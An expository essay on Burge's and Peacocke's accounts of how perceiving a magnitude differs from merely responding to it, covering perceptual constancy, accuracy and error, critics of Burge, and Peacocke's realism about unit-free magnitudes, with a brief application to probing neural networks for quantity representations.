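# Responding to a Quantity and Representing It: The Distinction in Burge and Peacocke, and What It Means for Reading Trained Networks

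## What is the difference between responding to a quantity and representing it?

Many things respond to quantities. The mercury in a thermometer rises with the temperature, a shadow lengthens with the height of whatever casts it, and a person looking at a flagpole goes into different visual states depending on how tall the pole is. Most philosophers of mind hold that only some of these responses represent the quantity. Two of them, Tyler Burge of the University of California, Los Angeles, and Christopher Peacocke of Columbia University and University College London, have tried to say which, and they disagree most sharply when the quantity is a length of time. The distinction now matters in practice too, because researchers claim to find representations of numbers, distances and times inside trained neural networks. Those claims need a test that shows whether a network represents a quantity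 or only responds to it, as a shadow does.

A pole of height h on level ground casts a shadow of length h / tan θ when the sun is at an elevation θ above the horizon. At 45 degrees, a 10-metre pole has a 10-metre shadow and an 11-metre pole has an 11-metre shadow. Peacocke (2014), in *Magnitudes*, uses this case to show that sizes explain things. The shadow is as long as it is because the pole is as tall as it is, and a shorter pole would, other things equal, have had a shorter shadow. This dependence holds whether or not anyone is watching. Yet hardly anyone would say that the shadow represents the pole's height, which suggests that representing a quantity takes more than depending on it.

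A pole's shadow does not represent the pole's height, however reliably the two vary together. While the sun stays put, the shadow tracks the height perfectly, better than any human eye does. But nothing about the shadow presents the pole as having one height rather than another, so no fact about the pole could make the shadow inaccurate. A surveyor who knows the sun's elevation can work out the height from the shadow, but then the surveyor represents the height and the shadow only supplies the evidence. The same caution applies when a researcher works out a quantity from the inner states of a machine.

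### The basic terms

A magnitude is a particular amount of some kind, such as the length that "1 metre" and "100 centimetres" both pick out. A magnitude type is the kind it belongs to, such as length, duration or mass. Not every definable number picks out a magnitude. Peacocke invents a figure for continents, which is the sum of the heights in metres of the highest mountain in each of a continent's countries, divided by the number of cars that people own there. The result is definite, but nothing happens because a continent has it. He thinks genuine magnitudes explain things. He leaves open whether g, the measure of general intelligence that the psychologist Charles Spearman calculated from scores on several tests, is a genuine magnitude.

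A state or behaviour is sensitive to a magnitude when it varies systematically with that magnitude. This definition doesn't settle whether anything represents the magnitude. A representation is a state that presents the world as being some way, and its accuracy conditions are how the world must be for the state to be correct. If a pole looks to someone about twice as tall as the hut beside it, her visual state is accurate if the pole is about twice as tall and inaccurate otherwise. The state has these accuracy conditions whether or not it is accurate. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014), Burge counts beliefs, perceptions and memories as representational because they are about something and can be accurate or inaccurate. He distinguishes them from pains and tickles; a tickle, taken by itself, is neither accurate nor inaccurate.

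The proximal stimulus is what reaches the sensor, such as the image on the retina, and the distal stimulus is the thing in the environment that caused it, such as a pole. Different scenes can produce the same image. For example, a 10-metre pole 50 metres away and a 20-metre pole 100 metres away produce images of the same height on the retina. A state that depends only on the height of the image is sensitive to the height of the pole, because a taller pole in the same spot produces a taller image, but it cannot distinguish a tall pole far away from a short one close by. People mostly can, because they have what psychologists call perceptual constancy. This is the capacity to perceive a distal property as the same while the proximal stimulation changes, and Burge bases his whole account on it.

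Peacocke says that perceptual representation of a property "goes beyond mere causal sensitivity" to it. Causal sensitivity isn't enough because every link in the chain from the pole to the experience, including the light, the retinal image and the firing of nerves, helps to cause the experience, yet the viewer sees only the pole. Peacocke still thinks it plausible that, in central cases and with the perceiver in working order, the magnitude itself has to explain the perception of it. But he thinks representation takes more than this, and he calls the question of what else it takes a substantive one.

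### Three ways to fall short

A system can respond to a magnitude without representing it as the amount it is. This can happen in three ways, and each takes different evidence to rule out, so a researcher who has ruled out one may not have addressed the others.

A system that responds to a quantity may represent nothing. Roots, for example, respond to gravity. According to *representing plants* (2017), an essay on whether plants have representations, special cells in the root tip contain grains slightly denser than the rest of the cell. When the root tips over, the grains drift to the new bottom, so where they settle depends on the root's angle. The essay argues that botanists have little need to suppose that the plant represents anything outside itself, and that supposing it would add nothing significant to the explanation. This is a reason to doubt that the plant represents anything, but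 it isn't proof. Burge takes a similar view of plants' sensitivity to light, the sensitivity of paramecia (single-celled organisms) to chemicals, and water pumps' sensitivity to the level of a liquid in *Origins of Perception*, a 2009 lecture translated into Portuguese by Barcellos (2026) in *Tradução do original “Origins of Perception”*. Someone may call the pump's state a representation of the level, but the word adds nothing to the causal account of how the pump works.

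Morgan (2018), in *Mindless accuracy*, argues that plants, too, have states with accuracy conditions that don't depend on an interpreter. If that is right, accuracy conditions can't be what distinguishes minds from everything else. There could still be a difference between sensitivity and representation, but representation would begin in simpler systems than Burge thinks, and many more systems would count as representing something.

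The system may instead represent a proxy, a different magnitude that varies with the one of interest. Someone who looks at an oak's trunk sees how thick it is. Oaks thicken as they age, so her visual state varies with the tree's age, and a scientist with access to that state could estimate the age from it. But she sees the thickness, not the age. To test this, we could show her a young oak that rich soil has made unusually thick. Her visual state would be in error if it represented age, but accurate if it represents thickness.

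Two magnitudes can be perfectly correlated and still be distinct. Peacocke asks us to suppose that all and only the things with a certain mass have a certain electric charge. Explaining what such a thing does by its mass would still differ from explaining it by its charge. In practice, proxies are hard to rule out because quantities tend to be correlated. Bigger collections take up more room, and journeys that take longer cover more distance, so an experimenter has to construct unusual cases in which these quantities vary separately. The same problem arises for kinds of thing, such as whether a frog sees flies or only small black objects that move in a certain way. Gross reports in *Perception and the Origins of Temporal Representation* that Burge thinks the frog's needs and surroundings cannot settle this by themselves, though they do rule out many of the stranger candidates that philosophers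 have proposed.

The remaining possibility is that the system represents the right magnitude, but not as an amount of its type. On Peacocke's account, when someone perceives a magnitude, she perceives it in a certain way, and it is also "given as a magnitude of a certain kind", such as height or weight. The kind can be missing. Suppose a laboratory assistant finds an instrument whose label has worn off. She looks at the needle and thinks, "That amount, whatever it is an amount of, is greater than yesterday's." If the instrument measures durations, her thought is about a duration, and it is correct or incorrect depending on that duration, but she doesn't think of it as a duration. She can rank it against other readings from the same dial, but she can't compare it with the hour she spent at lunch, because nothing in her thought marks it as time.

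Philosophers would say that she represents a duration, but not "as such", meaning not as a duration. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* explains that, for Burge, people can think about electrons as such without being infallible about what electrons are. Similarly, a child can represent a duration as a duration without knowing the physics of time and, on Peacocke's view, without using units such as seconds or minutes. Burge also holds that all representation is representation *as* something, so the assistant must represent the duration as something else, perhaps only as "this much". Anyone who attributes such a state to an animal or a machine should explain what the animal or machine represents the quantity as.

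### Why error matters

A thermometer with a damaged tube reads 15 degrees in a room at 20. The mercury's height is just the physical effect of the room's temperature on the damaged tube. There is no harm in calling the thermometer wrong, but the mistake depends on the people who marked the scale and take the reading for the temperature of the room. Without them, the column would still covary with the temperature, though less closely, so it would be a poor indicator without being wrong.

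Peacocke considers what a scientist might conclude when a device gives different values in what seem to be the same circumstances. She might conclude that the circumstances differ after all, that the device is a bad instrument for that measurement, or that there is no such magnitude. The last turned out to be true of cold, which some scientists and philosophers once took to be as real as heat. In each case, the scientist corrects a belief of her own without needing to suppose that the device held a mistaken one.

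When a state occurs without the condition it usually accompanies, that is a mistake only if the state fails to meet some standard. Suppose some state of an animal accompanies darkness nine times out of ten. In the tenth case, the state occurs without darkness, and the correlation alone doesn't make that a mistake. Gross notes that it is easy to talk of misrepresentation even where there is only a correlation, because a statistical correlation allows exceptions.

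According to *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, the most popular way to supply the standard is to treat error as malfunction, so that a structure can be in error only if its function is to carry information. Burge rejects this. In an interview credited to Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, he says that perception's job is "to get something right, not to get something done", whereas biological functions concern getting things done. A review of his book *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes his example of an animal whose predator detector goes off far too often, but whose false alarms make it stronger and more agile. The detector repeatedly misrepresents, and this makes the animal fitter.

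A defender of functions can reply that the detector still has the function of picking out predators, even if its false alarms are useful, and so it malfunctions when it raises one. Burge answers that detection is not in itself a biological function, and that what matters biologically is the detector's contribution to the animal's response and so to its fitness. The dispute then depends on how finely biology can specify what a structure is for, which is a hard question. But both sides accept that a state can represent something only if it has a standard it can fail to meet, and that correlation alone doesn't provide one.

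It is also too easy to impose a standard of accuracy from outside. In the lecture that Barcellos translated, Burge remarks that one could treat a planet's orbital state as a more or less accurate representation of its normal path around the sun. Describing the orbit this way would not teach us any astronomy.

Sensations of temperature are hard to classify. If someone comes in from the snow and puts a cold hand under a lukewarm tap, the water feels hot. It is unclear whether her sense of temperature is wrong about the water or just a poor indicator of it. Schwarz, in *Review of Tyler Burge*, reads Burge as holding that sensations of heat and cold represent nothing, and he finds that hard to accept. The sense of temperature does seem to misrepresent how hot things are sometimes, and if the sensation has no content, it is unclear how it leads to a belief about the water. The complaint is fair,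 but people call a thermometer wrong just as readily as the hand, so their use of the word can't be the test of whether something represents. There has to be some further reason to think that the accuracy or inaccuracy belongs to the state itself.

### Why nobody can look up what a network's states stand for

A neural network is a program that passes numbers through many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and puts the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation for that input. The designers choose the layout and a goal, such as predicting the next word of a text, but they don't choose the weights. Training typically starts with random weights, then repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. In an ordinary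 program, a programmer who stores a temperature can name the variable "temperature", so anyone reading the code can see what the number is for. Training doesn't label units this way, so researchers can read the exact value of every activation without knowing what it is for. A unit may also respond to several unrelated things, and a single quantity may affect thousands of units.

Training reduces a difference that engineers call the network's "error". But the designers set the standard for this error, much as the makers of a thermometer set its scale, and that standard usually applies to the output, not to the activations between input and output.

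Suppose researchers find a pattern of activations in a route-planning network that rises and falls with the duration of the journey. They might find it with a probe, a small model trained to predict the duration from the activations. This shows that the pattern is sensitive to duration. The pattern may still represent nothing, like the grains in the root. It may represent the length of the road, which usually grows with the duration, or it may represent the duration only as an amount of something, without marking it as time. A traffic jam would help to separate duration from road length, since the journey takes longer while the road stays the same, but it would not show that the pattern represents anything.

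## How does Burge tell perception from the mere registration of information?

Burge's test for representation is whether scientists have to mention a state's accuracy to explain the state. They don't have to for a pole's shadow, whose length follows from the pole's height and the sun's elevation. Burge thinks vision is different, because vision scientists want to know how people and animals see things as they are, and why they sometimes fail.

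Burge set out this view in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). *Perception* (2022) again treats perception as the most primitive type of representational mind, and develops a formal semantics for perceptual states. One of its chapters presents perceptual constancy as a natural kind, a grouping that scientists find in the world, as chemists found the elements.

### Registering information

Burge uses "information registration" broadly. In the simplest sense, a state registers information about something if the two tend to vary together. Some theorists also require that the thing cause the state, and others that the correlation serve a biological function. Burge counts these relations as registration too. In the lecture that Barcellos translated, he says that scientists explain this kind of sensing without appealing to accuracy. They cite what reaches the sensors, how the nervous system weights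 and combines the signals, what the resulting states correlate with, and how those correlations help the organism.

Registration can support impressive behaviour. Many ants leave the nest by a winding route and then walk home in a nearly straight line, which biologists call path integration. If an ant goes 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, the nest is 50 metres away, and some internal state has to vary with that distance and direction for the ant to set off the right way. Burge denies that this state must represent the distance. In some animals, the nervous system keeps a running total based on the energy spent on each step and the strain on the joints at each turn, and this total correlates with the way home. But these inputs register only what happens in the legs, and Burge argues that calculation can't make the total refer to space if the inputs don't. He allows that the total does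 represent space in animals whose inputs already include the perception of spatial properties.

As it stands, this argument would also rule out visual perception. The receptors in the eye register only the light that falls on them, and Burge says that this registration isn't yet perception. But he thinks that processing in the visual system turns it into the perception of things in space. So some processing must be able to add what the ant's running total can't, and Burge has to say what is special about that processing.

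### Two poles and one angle

His answer starts from the fact that different scenes can cast the same image on the retina, which he calls the underdetermination problem. Take a pole of height h at a distance d, with its middle at eye level. It subtends an angle of 2 arctan(h / 2d) at the eye, which gives these values for two poles at two distances:

| Height of pole | Distance | Angle at the eye |
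|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 10 m | 5.7° |
| 2 m | 20 m | 5.7° |
| 1 m | 20 m | 2.9° |
| 2 m | 10 m | 11.4° |

A state that follows only the angle can't separate a pole's height from its distance. It is the same for a 1-metre pole at 10 metres and a 2-metre pole at 20 metres, and it halves when the 1-metre pole moves from 10 metres to 20 metres, although the pole hasn't shrunk.

A system with size constancy separates them by using distance. Height equals 2d tan(angle / 2), so an angle of 5.7 degrees goes with 1 metre if the pole is 10 metres away and with 2 metres if it is 20 metres away. When the 1-metre pole moves back from 10 metres to 20, the angle halves while the distance doubles, and the result is still 1 metre. (A visual system doesn't have to use metres, or this exact formula, as long as it combines angle and distance in roughly this way.)

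Vision estimates distance partly from how far the two eyes turn inward to look at the same point, but Ganson, Bronner and Kerr note in *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content* that this doesn't help beyond about six metres. For the poles, vision has to rely on other cues, such as the texture of the ground, and these can mislead. Suppose a dip in the ground makes the 2-metre pole look 10 metres away when it is really 20. It will then look about 1 metre tall. The retina has registered the angle correctly and the processing has run as usual, yet the resulting state is wrong about the pole. Burge thinks psychologists need the notion of accuracy to describe this kind of failure.

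He calls the regularities in this processing "formation principles". They favour one of the many scenes that could have produced an image, usually a likely one. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, give the example of someone walking round a square table. The changing images could have come from a table that was changing shape, but such tables are rare, so a visual system that ignores that possibility will seldom go wrong. The perceiver doesn't need to know any of this. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge holds that a perceptual system no more represents its formation principles than the solar system represents Kepler's laws.

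Burge calls the result objectification. The system separates what is due to the perceiver's own position and sensors from what belongs to the thing perceived. It does this through perceptual constancies, and Burge conjectures that a sensory system is perceptual if and only if it has some. Simple animals such as bees and spiders have constancies, so they count as perceivers even though they have no beliefs. Burge doesn't require a separate constancy for everything an animal perceives. An animal can perceive time without a constancy for time, for example, if its sensitivity to time serves its perception of something else.

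### The salmon and the newspaper

Gross reports a simplified version of Burge's account of how salmon find their way back to the stream where they hatched. As a salmon swims, its head swings from side to side, sampling the water on each side for chemicals it met on its way out to sea. It then heads for the side with the higher concentration. Its inner state comes to correlate with the direction of the breeding ground, and it holds its course while the water around it changes, which is a constancy in a loose sense. But the comparison of concentrations and its link to the muscles fully explain this behavior, so saying that the salmon also represents the direction of home would add nothing to the explanation.

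Gross contrasts this with the look of newsprint. The amount of light a surface sends to the eye depends on how much light falls on it and what share it reflects. If white paper reflects 80% and black ink 5%, then under a lamp that supplies 100 units of light, the paper sends back 80. In sunlight at 100,000 units, the ink sends back 5,000, more than sixty times as much as the paper under the lamp. Yet the ink in sunlight still looks black, and the paper under the lamp still looks white. This is lightness constancy, and Burge argues that the best explanations of it describe operations on representations.

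One such explanation is the anchoring theory that Gilchrist and others published in 1999. As Ganson and colleagues describe it, the visual system works from the relative amounts of light across a scene and treats the highest amount as white. Ink reflects one sixteenth as much light as the paper beside it, both indoors and out, so it looks equally dark in both places. The rule also predicts illusions. If a beam of light in a dark room makes a grey card the brightest thing in view, the card should look white. To explain why we see the ink's shade correctly but not the card's, a psychologist has to compare each surface's apparent shade with its actual shade.

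A sceptic will say that the salmon can go wrong too, since it may swim up the wrong river if someone empties a barrel of the right chemical into it. And if the salmon only compares two concentrations, the visual system on this theory only compares two amounts of light. Burge separates the cases by structure rather than complexity, since he thinks some highly complex sensory systems don't perceive anything. In his view, a perceptual constancy has a structure suited to one attribute in the environment. A system for lightness has to cope with changes in illumination, and a system for size with changes in distance. In non-perceptual sensing, he says, the tolerance for variation tends to be much the same whatever the animal is sensing.

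This difference is real, but it is a difference in tendency, and it doesn't by itself show that the explanation has to appeal to accuracy. The sceptic can still describe the grey card without mentioning accuracy, by saying that the card sent back the most light, so the visual system went into the state that usually goes with white. Burge has to claim that this description leaves out what vision scientists are trying to explain.

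### Can constancy settle a disputed case?

Burge admits that he can't define perception by perceptual constancy, because the definition would be circular, and he doesn't try to explain perceptual constancy in other terms. Many mechanisms, including the salmon's, keep a response steady while stimulation varies. A constancy counts as *perceptual* because its mechanism operates on representations, so any system with perceptual constancies trivially represents something. Burge's further claim that every perceptual system has constancies isn't trivial, and he offers it mainly as an empirical conjecture about the perceptual systems that actually exist.

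This need not be a problem for Burge. In the interview credited to Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, he says that representational content "earns its place in science through its role in successful scientific explanation", and he sees no reason why psychologists must translate their terms into those of biology or physics. Chemists, after all, worked with elements long before anyone could say what made an atom belong to one element rather than another.

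It does limit how constancy can be used in an argument, however. Suppose a crab on a flat beach runs from anything that rises above the horizon. The horizon is level with the crab's eyes, so anything that rises above it is taller than the crab's eye height, at any distance. The crab would therefore respond to tall things and ignore short ones at every distance, without using information about distance. This behavior looks like size constancy, but whether it is a perceptual constancy depends on whether the crab's state represents height, which is what we wanted to know. Gross concludes that Burge's notion gives no criterion for disputed cases, and points out that this also prevents anyone from using constancy to define representation in terms of biological function.

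Constancy still has some use as a test if Burge's conjecture is right. A crab that ran from anything filling more than 10 degrees of its view, near or far, would fail to show size constancy, and this would count against the claim that it perceives size. But passing the test wouldn't be enough to establish that claim, so Burge also needs his explanatory rule. Under that rule, the beach crab seems only to register information, since the position of the horizon in the image accounts for everything the crab does.

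The crab also illustrates a worry about the constancies Burge relies on. *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function* (Springle 2019) lists Olin (2016) among the critics of Burge's treatment of them. Olin concludes that Burge hasn't secured the distinction between perception and mere sensation, partly because some constancies might depend on features of the stimulation that stay fixed while the rest changes. In colour vision, for example, the ratio between the receptor responses to two surfaces can stay nearly the same when the lighting changes. A visual system that followed this ratio could keep the relation between the two colours steady without computing anything about the lighting.

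Burge can reply that a ratio at the retina is still ambiguous. The same ratio could come from two surfaces under one lamp or from one surface partly in coloured light. A system that treats it as a difference between surfaces favours one possible cause over another, and can be wrong. This is a fair answer for colour, but it also applies to the crab, which would run from a short object on a mound. If ambiguity plus a useful bias were enough for representation, the crab would represent height after all.

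### Distance and direction

Ganson and colleagues raise the same objection with two cases from perceptual psychology, the first of which is seeing distance. When both eyes look at a nearby point, their lines of sight meet there, and the angle between them depends on how far away the point is. For eyes 6.5 centimetres apart, the angle is about 3.7 degrees for a point one metre straight ahead and about 1.9 degrees at two metres. Each angle corresponds to exactly one distance, so if the brain registers how far the eyes have turned, it can work out the distance by simple geometry. It needs no principle that favours one scene over others. Yet Burge treats seeing distance in this way as a central example of perception.

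In *Origins of Objectivity*, Burge says that the geometry doesn't guarantee that anything is seen at that location, and that the stimulation may be abnormal. Ganson and colleagues find it hard to see an argument here, because the distance to the point where the lines meet is fixed whether or not anything is there. But an argument can be built from an example. Suppose someone wears prism glasses that bend the light, so that she has to turn her eyes inward by 3.7 degrees to look at a cup two metres away. The geometry gives a distance of one metre, which is correct for the point where her eyes are aimed but wrong for the cup. So whether the inputs suffice depends on which distance her visual state is about. If it is about the distance to the cup, as Burge holds, the inputs underdetermine that distance.

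The other case is the direction of motion. Fruit flies turn with the movement of the scene around them, so they need to discount the movement across the eye that their own turning causes. If a fly turns left at 10 degrees a second while the scene moves left at 4, the scene sweeps across its eye to the right at 6. Adding the fly's own turn back in gives the scene's actual motion, 4 degrees a second to the left. Ganson and colleagues think it plausible that the fly's visual system can do this using a copy of the commands sent to its muscles. Psychologists call this ability direction constancy. On Ganson and colleagues' reading, Burge denies that every such case is a genuine constancy, and would probably call this one "computation without representation", because the inputs already determine the answer. They regard this as an ad hoc way of saving his theory.

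The complaint has force because the defence that works for the cup also works for the fly. If a gust of wind spins the fly round, its muscles have received no command to turn, so by the same sum the whole sweep counts as movement of the scene. The inputs underdetermine the movement of the scene just as they underdetermine the distance of the cup. The same is true of the salmon, as the barrel of chemical shows. Nearly every sensor responds to something nearby that more than one distant cause could have produced, so underdetermination can't separate perception from registration. Burge needs a further reason to treat the eyes' geometry and the fly's sum differently.

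Ganson and colleagues also doubt that distance constancy is a kind that would interest psychologists. Burge describes it as the capacity to see things as being at a given distance although they differ in colour, shape and texture. People plainly have this capacity, but Ganson and colleagues find nothing in it like the problem that makes lightness constancy interesting. The light reaching the eye depends on both the lamp and the surface, and the visual system has to separate their contributions. A square that changes from red to blue can still look the same distance away, but the visual system doesn't have to separate colour from distance for that to happen.

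### Smell, taste and pain

If Burge broadens the notion of constancy to include distance, he may have to count as perceptual some senses that he wants to exclude. Coliva (2012), in *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, Oxford, by Tyler Burge*, reports that Burge finds no constancies in smell or taste and so classes both as non-perceptual. He thinks that the blends of chemicals that reach the nose are too shapeless to support objectification, and that the mixtures that matter to taste are already in the mouth.

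Ganson and colleagues reply that if any stability through changing stimulation counts as constancy, then taste and pain have it too. A drinker can go on detecting the juniper in gin while someone dilutes it in steps just large enough to notice, and a pain can keep its burning quality through small changes in the intensity of the stimulus. Burge denies that all selective responses to stimulation mark a perceptual constancy. But he does count stability of distance through changes of colour and shape, and Ganson and colleagues see no way for him to count that and exclude the stability of the juniper taste. He might say that this stability lies in the drinker's judgement. They answer that animals incapable of judgement show measurable stability too.

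The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suspects that the whole account relies too heavily on vision. Burge's lecture partly answers this by finding constancies in touch, hearing, the sense of one's own body and bat sonar. Bats can locate different objects at the same place even when the objects return very different echoes. Burge also prefers to ask whether a particular capacity is perceptual, rather than classify a whole sense. Saltiness on the tongue correlates so directly with the salt in the food that there is no change of perspective to allow for. But people can often tell where on the tongue they taste something, and this draws on a sense of the body that does have constancies. Similarly, he says that the painful quality of a pain seems to involve no perception, but its location often does.

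This makes his position more flexible, and he accepts that researchers could still find constancies in smell. But steadiness alone isn't enough, as the gin example shows. A case like lightness is more promising, where two factors affect the same stimulus and the animal responds to one while allowing for the other. For instance, an animal might tell a faint source of an odour close by from a strong source further away. Burge still couldn't call this perception without an explanation in terms of accuracy.

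### Does the content do any work?

Even when an animal has a perceptual constancy, the content of the resulting state may not help explain what the animal does. Ganson and colleagues take this objection from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Suppose a rat in a maze finds that white walls lead to food and starts to follow them. If the food stopped appearing there, the rat would give up, so its behaviour depends on what the sight of white indicates. The bacterium *E. coli*, by contrast, has receptors that make it more likely to change direction where the water is too warm or too cold, and it would respond in the same way even if the states of those receptors came to indicate something else. Now take an animal that has size constancy and flees by instinct from anything large. Like the bacterium, it would go on fleeing whenever it was in that perceptual state, even if the state came to indicate something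 else. So although the constancy explains how the animal picks out large things, the content of the state doesn't explain why it flees.

Burge's objection to Dretske's alternative is that the relevant theories of learning already assume representation, so representation can't begin with learning. This doesn't answer the point about instinct. Burge could give a better answer: vision scientists use content to explain how a perceptual state arises, whatever the animal then does. Content could therefore be necessary to explain why the animal saw something as large, even if it adds nothing to the explanation of why the animal ran. To defeat this reply, a critic would have to show that scientists can also explain why the thing looked large without appealing to accuracy.

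Drawing on the philosopher John Haugeland, Adams and Maher distinguish recognising a thing from responding to it, because recognition can be mistaken and a response is just whatever happens. On their description, a constancy mechanism produces one type of response to many different inputs, and that response correlates with one type of distant cause. It is still a response, so they argue that if simpler sensory responses don't represent anything, constancy mechanisms don't either, because the difference between the two is too slight.

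Burge's concession about circularity allows him to agree that a mechanism described in Adams and Maher's neutral terms might represent nothing, since he never claimed that constancy in that sense was enough for representation. But if the neutral description leaves open whether there is representation, his case depends entirely on the claim that vision science needs more than that description.

### How much does vision science commit itself to?

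Psychologists who study vision talk of representations, but Ganson and colleagues assume that most of them use the word in a thin sense that would also cover a thermostat. Burge bases his case on scientific practice rather than on the word. In *Some Remarks on Perceptual Constancies* (2017), a talk for the cognitive science centre at Rutgers University, he said that science uses one type of explanation for perception and another for mere registration. Ganson and colleagues interpret that practice differently, and deny that mainstream psychology favours Burge's view over its rivals.

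Springle challenges Burge's reading. She points out that some computer vision researchers now ask how a system could guide a particular action, rather than how it could build a true description of a scene. A surveillance system can steer a camera to follow a suspect without identifying what it is following. Research on biological vision has taken up the same approach. If the job of vision is to guide action, its states may have conditions under which they are appropriate, instead of conditions under which they are accurate.

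She also cites evidence that constancy is often incomplete. In experiments going back to the 1930s, people tended to report sizes slightly smaller than the real ones. A 1977 review by Carlson found that the answers also depended on the question. People asked how big a thing looked gave the right size or one that was too small, while people asked how big it really was gave the right size or one that was too large. In 1902, Hillebrand had people arrange cords on a table so that the cords looked parallel, and they set them further apart at the far end. Springle infers from such findings that the constancies probably don't serve to represent objects with the properties they really have.

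The cords are weaker evidence against Burge than they appear. People who set diverging cords and see them as parallel are making an error, and calling it an error applies a standard of accuracy. Burge claims that psychologists explain perception by reference to accuracy and error, not that perception is usually perfect. He could also say that a distant pole looks different from a near one because vision represents the same height in two ways. This reply is less convincing for the cords, because people took lines that weren't parallel to be parallel, rather than just seeing parallel lines in an unusual way.

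Springle's question about the purpose of vision is harder to answer. An engineer can call the camera's aim accurate or inaccurate, but she can also describe everything it does in terms of keeping the suspect in the frame. Burge is right about animals only if some findings about vision can't be redescribed in this way. Size constancy is a good candidate, because the same estimate of a pole's height can serve many actions, such as climbing it, ducking under it or comparing it with another pole. An error in the estimate would then affect all of them, and one mistake about the height would explain the failures more simply than a separate fault in each action. This argument supports attributing accuracy conditions to particular animals with particular abilities. It gives less support to Burge's claim that perceptual constancy always involves representation, even in an animal that uses the constancy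 for one fixed response.

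## What does it take, on Peacocke's account, to perceive a magnitude?

Peacocke starts from the magnitudes people perceive, such as heights and durations, whereas Burge starts from what vision scientists have to explain. Peacocke thinks philosophers should say what these magnitudes are before saying how a mind represents them. If a pole's height is real and has effects, it can cause someone to see the pole as having that height.

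### The pole and the rod in Paris

A pole's height explains the length of its shadow, and Peacocke takes such explanations literally. Other objects of the same height have nothing to do with the shadow. If someone knocked down every watchtower and fence as high as a 10-metre pole, the pole would cast the same shadow. This counts against some philosophers who would rather do without heights and speak only of the objects that have them. They might say that the pole is just a member of the set of things 10 metres high, but that set includes the watchtowers and fences.

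Another proposal is that to be 10 metres high is to be ten times as long as some standard object, such as the metal rod in Paris that once defined the metre. Peacocke replies that the rod doesn't explain the length of the shadow either. The shadow is as long as it is because the pole has a certain height, which happens to be ten times the length of the rod. Similarly, an avalanche that flattened a forest would still have flattened it if someone had filed down the standard gram. The rod only helps people to say which height they mean, much as GPS coordinates help them to say which region of the earth they mean.

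Marshall (2023), in *Extensive Magnitudes*, introduces two papers critical of this realism. Geoff Lee argues that higher-level magnitudes reduce to more fundamental physical ones. Zee Perry argues that realists can't explain why a body's mass, added up from the masses of its parts, fits the way the body moves. Peacocke's account of perception could probably still be true if Lee is right. Someone who reduces heights to more basic magnitudes can still say that a pole's height explains what a person sees, just as someone who reduces heat to the motion of molecules can still say that heat cooked the egg.

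### Ratios without units

The laws of physics seem to give numbers a larger role. In Newton's law, force equals mass times acceleration, but it isn't clear what it would mean to multiply a mass by an acceleration, as we multiply two numbers. Peacocke answers that the numbers in such a law express ratios. To say that a stone has a mass of 7 grams is to say that the ratio of its mass to a standard mass is 7 to 1. On this reading of the law, the ratio between two forces equals the ratio between the masses multiplied by the ratio between the accelerations. If one sledge has twice the mass of another and three times its acceleration, the force on it is six times as great, whatever the units.

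This helps only if Peacocke can say what a ratio is without using units or real numbers (the whole numbers, fractions and unending decimals that together mark every point on a line). He takes a definition from the logician Dana Scott, who in 1963 worked out a modern version of an ancient Greek theory of proportion. For two pairs of magnitudes, x and y, and z and w:

x : y = z : w if and only if, for all whole numbers m and n, m·x < n·y exactly when m·z < n·w.

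Here m·x is the sum of m copies of x. If x is the length of a plank, m·x is the length of m such planks laid end to end.

Peacocke illustrates the definition with the ratios 4:7 and 5:8. To show that they differ, we need one pair of whole numbers that gives different answers for the two ratios. He uses 13 and 8:

| Ratio | 13 copies of the first | 8 copies of the second | Is the first total smaller? |
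|---|---|---|---|
| 4:7 | 52 | 56 | Yes |
| 5:8 | 65 | 64 | No |

The test works because 8/13 (about 0.615) lies between 4/7 (about 0.571) and 5/8 (0.625). One can apply it by counting and comparing, without calculating these decimals. If no pair of whole numbers gives different answers, the two ratios are the same.

Magnitudes of one type can therefore stand in the same ratio as magnitudes of another. A 1-metre plank is to a 50-centimetre plank as a 30-second note is to a 15-second note. Each ratio is between two magnitudes of the same type, so nobody has to compare a plank with a note.

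Because the definition relies on adding copies together, it suits what Marshall calls extensive magnitudes, such as distance and area. Temperature isn't one of them, since two buckets of water at 20 degrees don't make one bucket at 40. Peacocke notes that temperatures obey different axioms, but thinks a similar case for realism applies to them.

### What someone sees when she sees a height

On Peacocke's account, someone who perceives a magnitude sees an object in a certain way, and sees the object's magnitude M both in a certain way and as a magnitude of a certain type. Suppose a woman in a wide square sees a flagpole far to her left. She sees it as that pole over there, and she sees its magnitude M as a height. Far to her right is another pole of exactly the same height, but she doesn't notice that they match. Peacocke's account implies that she sees one height in two ways, just as someone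 might know a man both as her neighbour and as a voice on the radio without realising they are the same person.

The letter M stands for the height itself, not for a number of metres. People don't see lengths in centimetres or feel weights in grams. An experienced carpenter may know at a glance that an edge is about 10 centimetres long, but Peacocke says she has two abilities. She sees the length, as her apprentice does, and she can tell that it is about 10 centimetres, which the apprentice can't. The same goes for action. Someone who reaches up in the dark for a familiar light cord intends to reach a certain height above her shoulder, but needn't think of that height in any standard unit.

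Peacocke's main explanation is that the magnitudes that cause our perceptions don't involve units either, so perception represents them as they are. This explanation is incomplete, because a system can add a unit after responding to a magnitude. A builder's laser measure responds to the same unit-free length as the carpenter's eye, but it displays "0.10 m". The explanation therefore also requires that nothing in the perceiver adds a unit. Peacocke does say this about perceptual states, and he also says that the computations behind perception must work on unit-free magnitudes. Whether a given brain works this way is partly a question for psychologists, because a visual system might measure everything against the body's own size.

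### From causing to representing

Peacocke holds that magnitudes must cause our perceptions of them, at least in central cases, and he credits this requirement to earlier work by Burge as well as his own. The restriction to central cases leaves room for mistakes. A warped window can make a 2-metre pole look 3 metres tall, even though no 3-metre height is there to cause the experience. But experiences of this kind wouldn't be experiences of height if heights never caused them.

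The causal requirement rules out some proxies but not others. In the imaginary case where a certain mass always goes with a certain charge, someone who feels how heavy an object is responds to its mass, and its charge plays no part. But an oak is thick because it is old, so its age also helps to explain what someone sees when she looks at the trunk. The image on her retina helps to explain it too.

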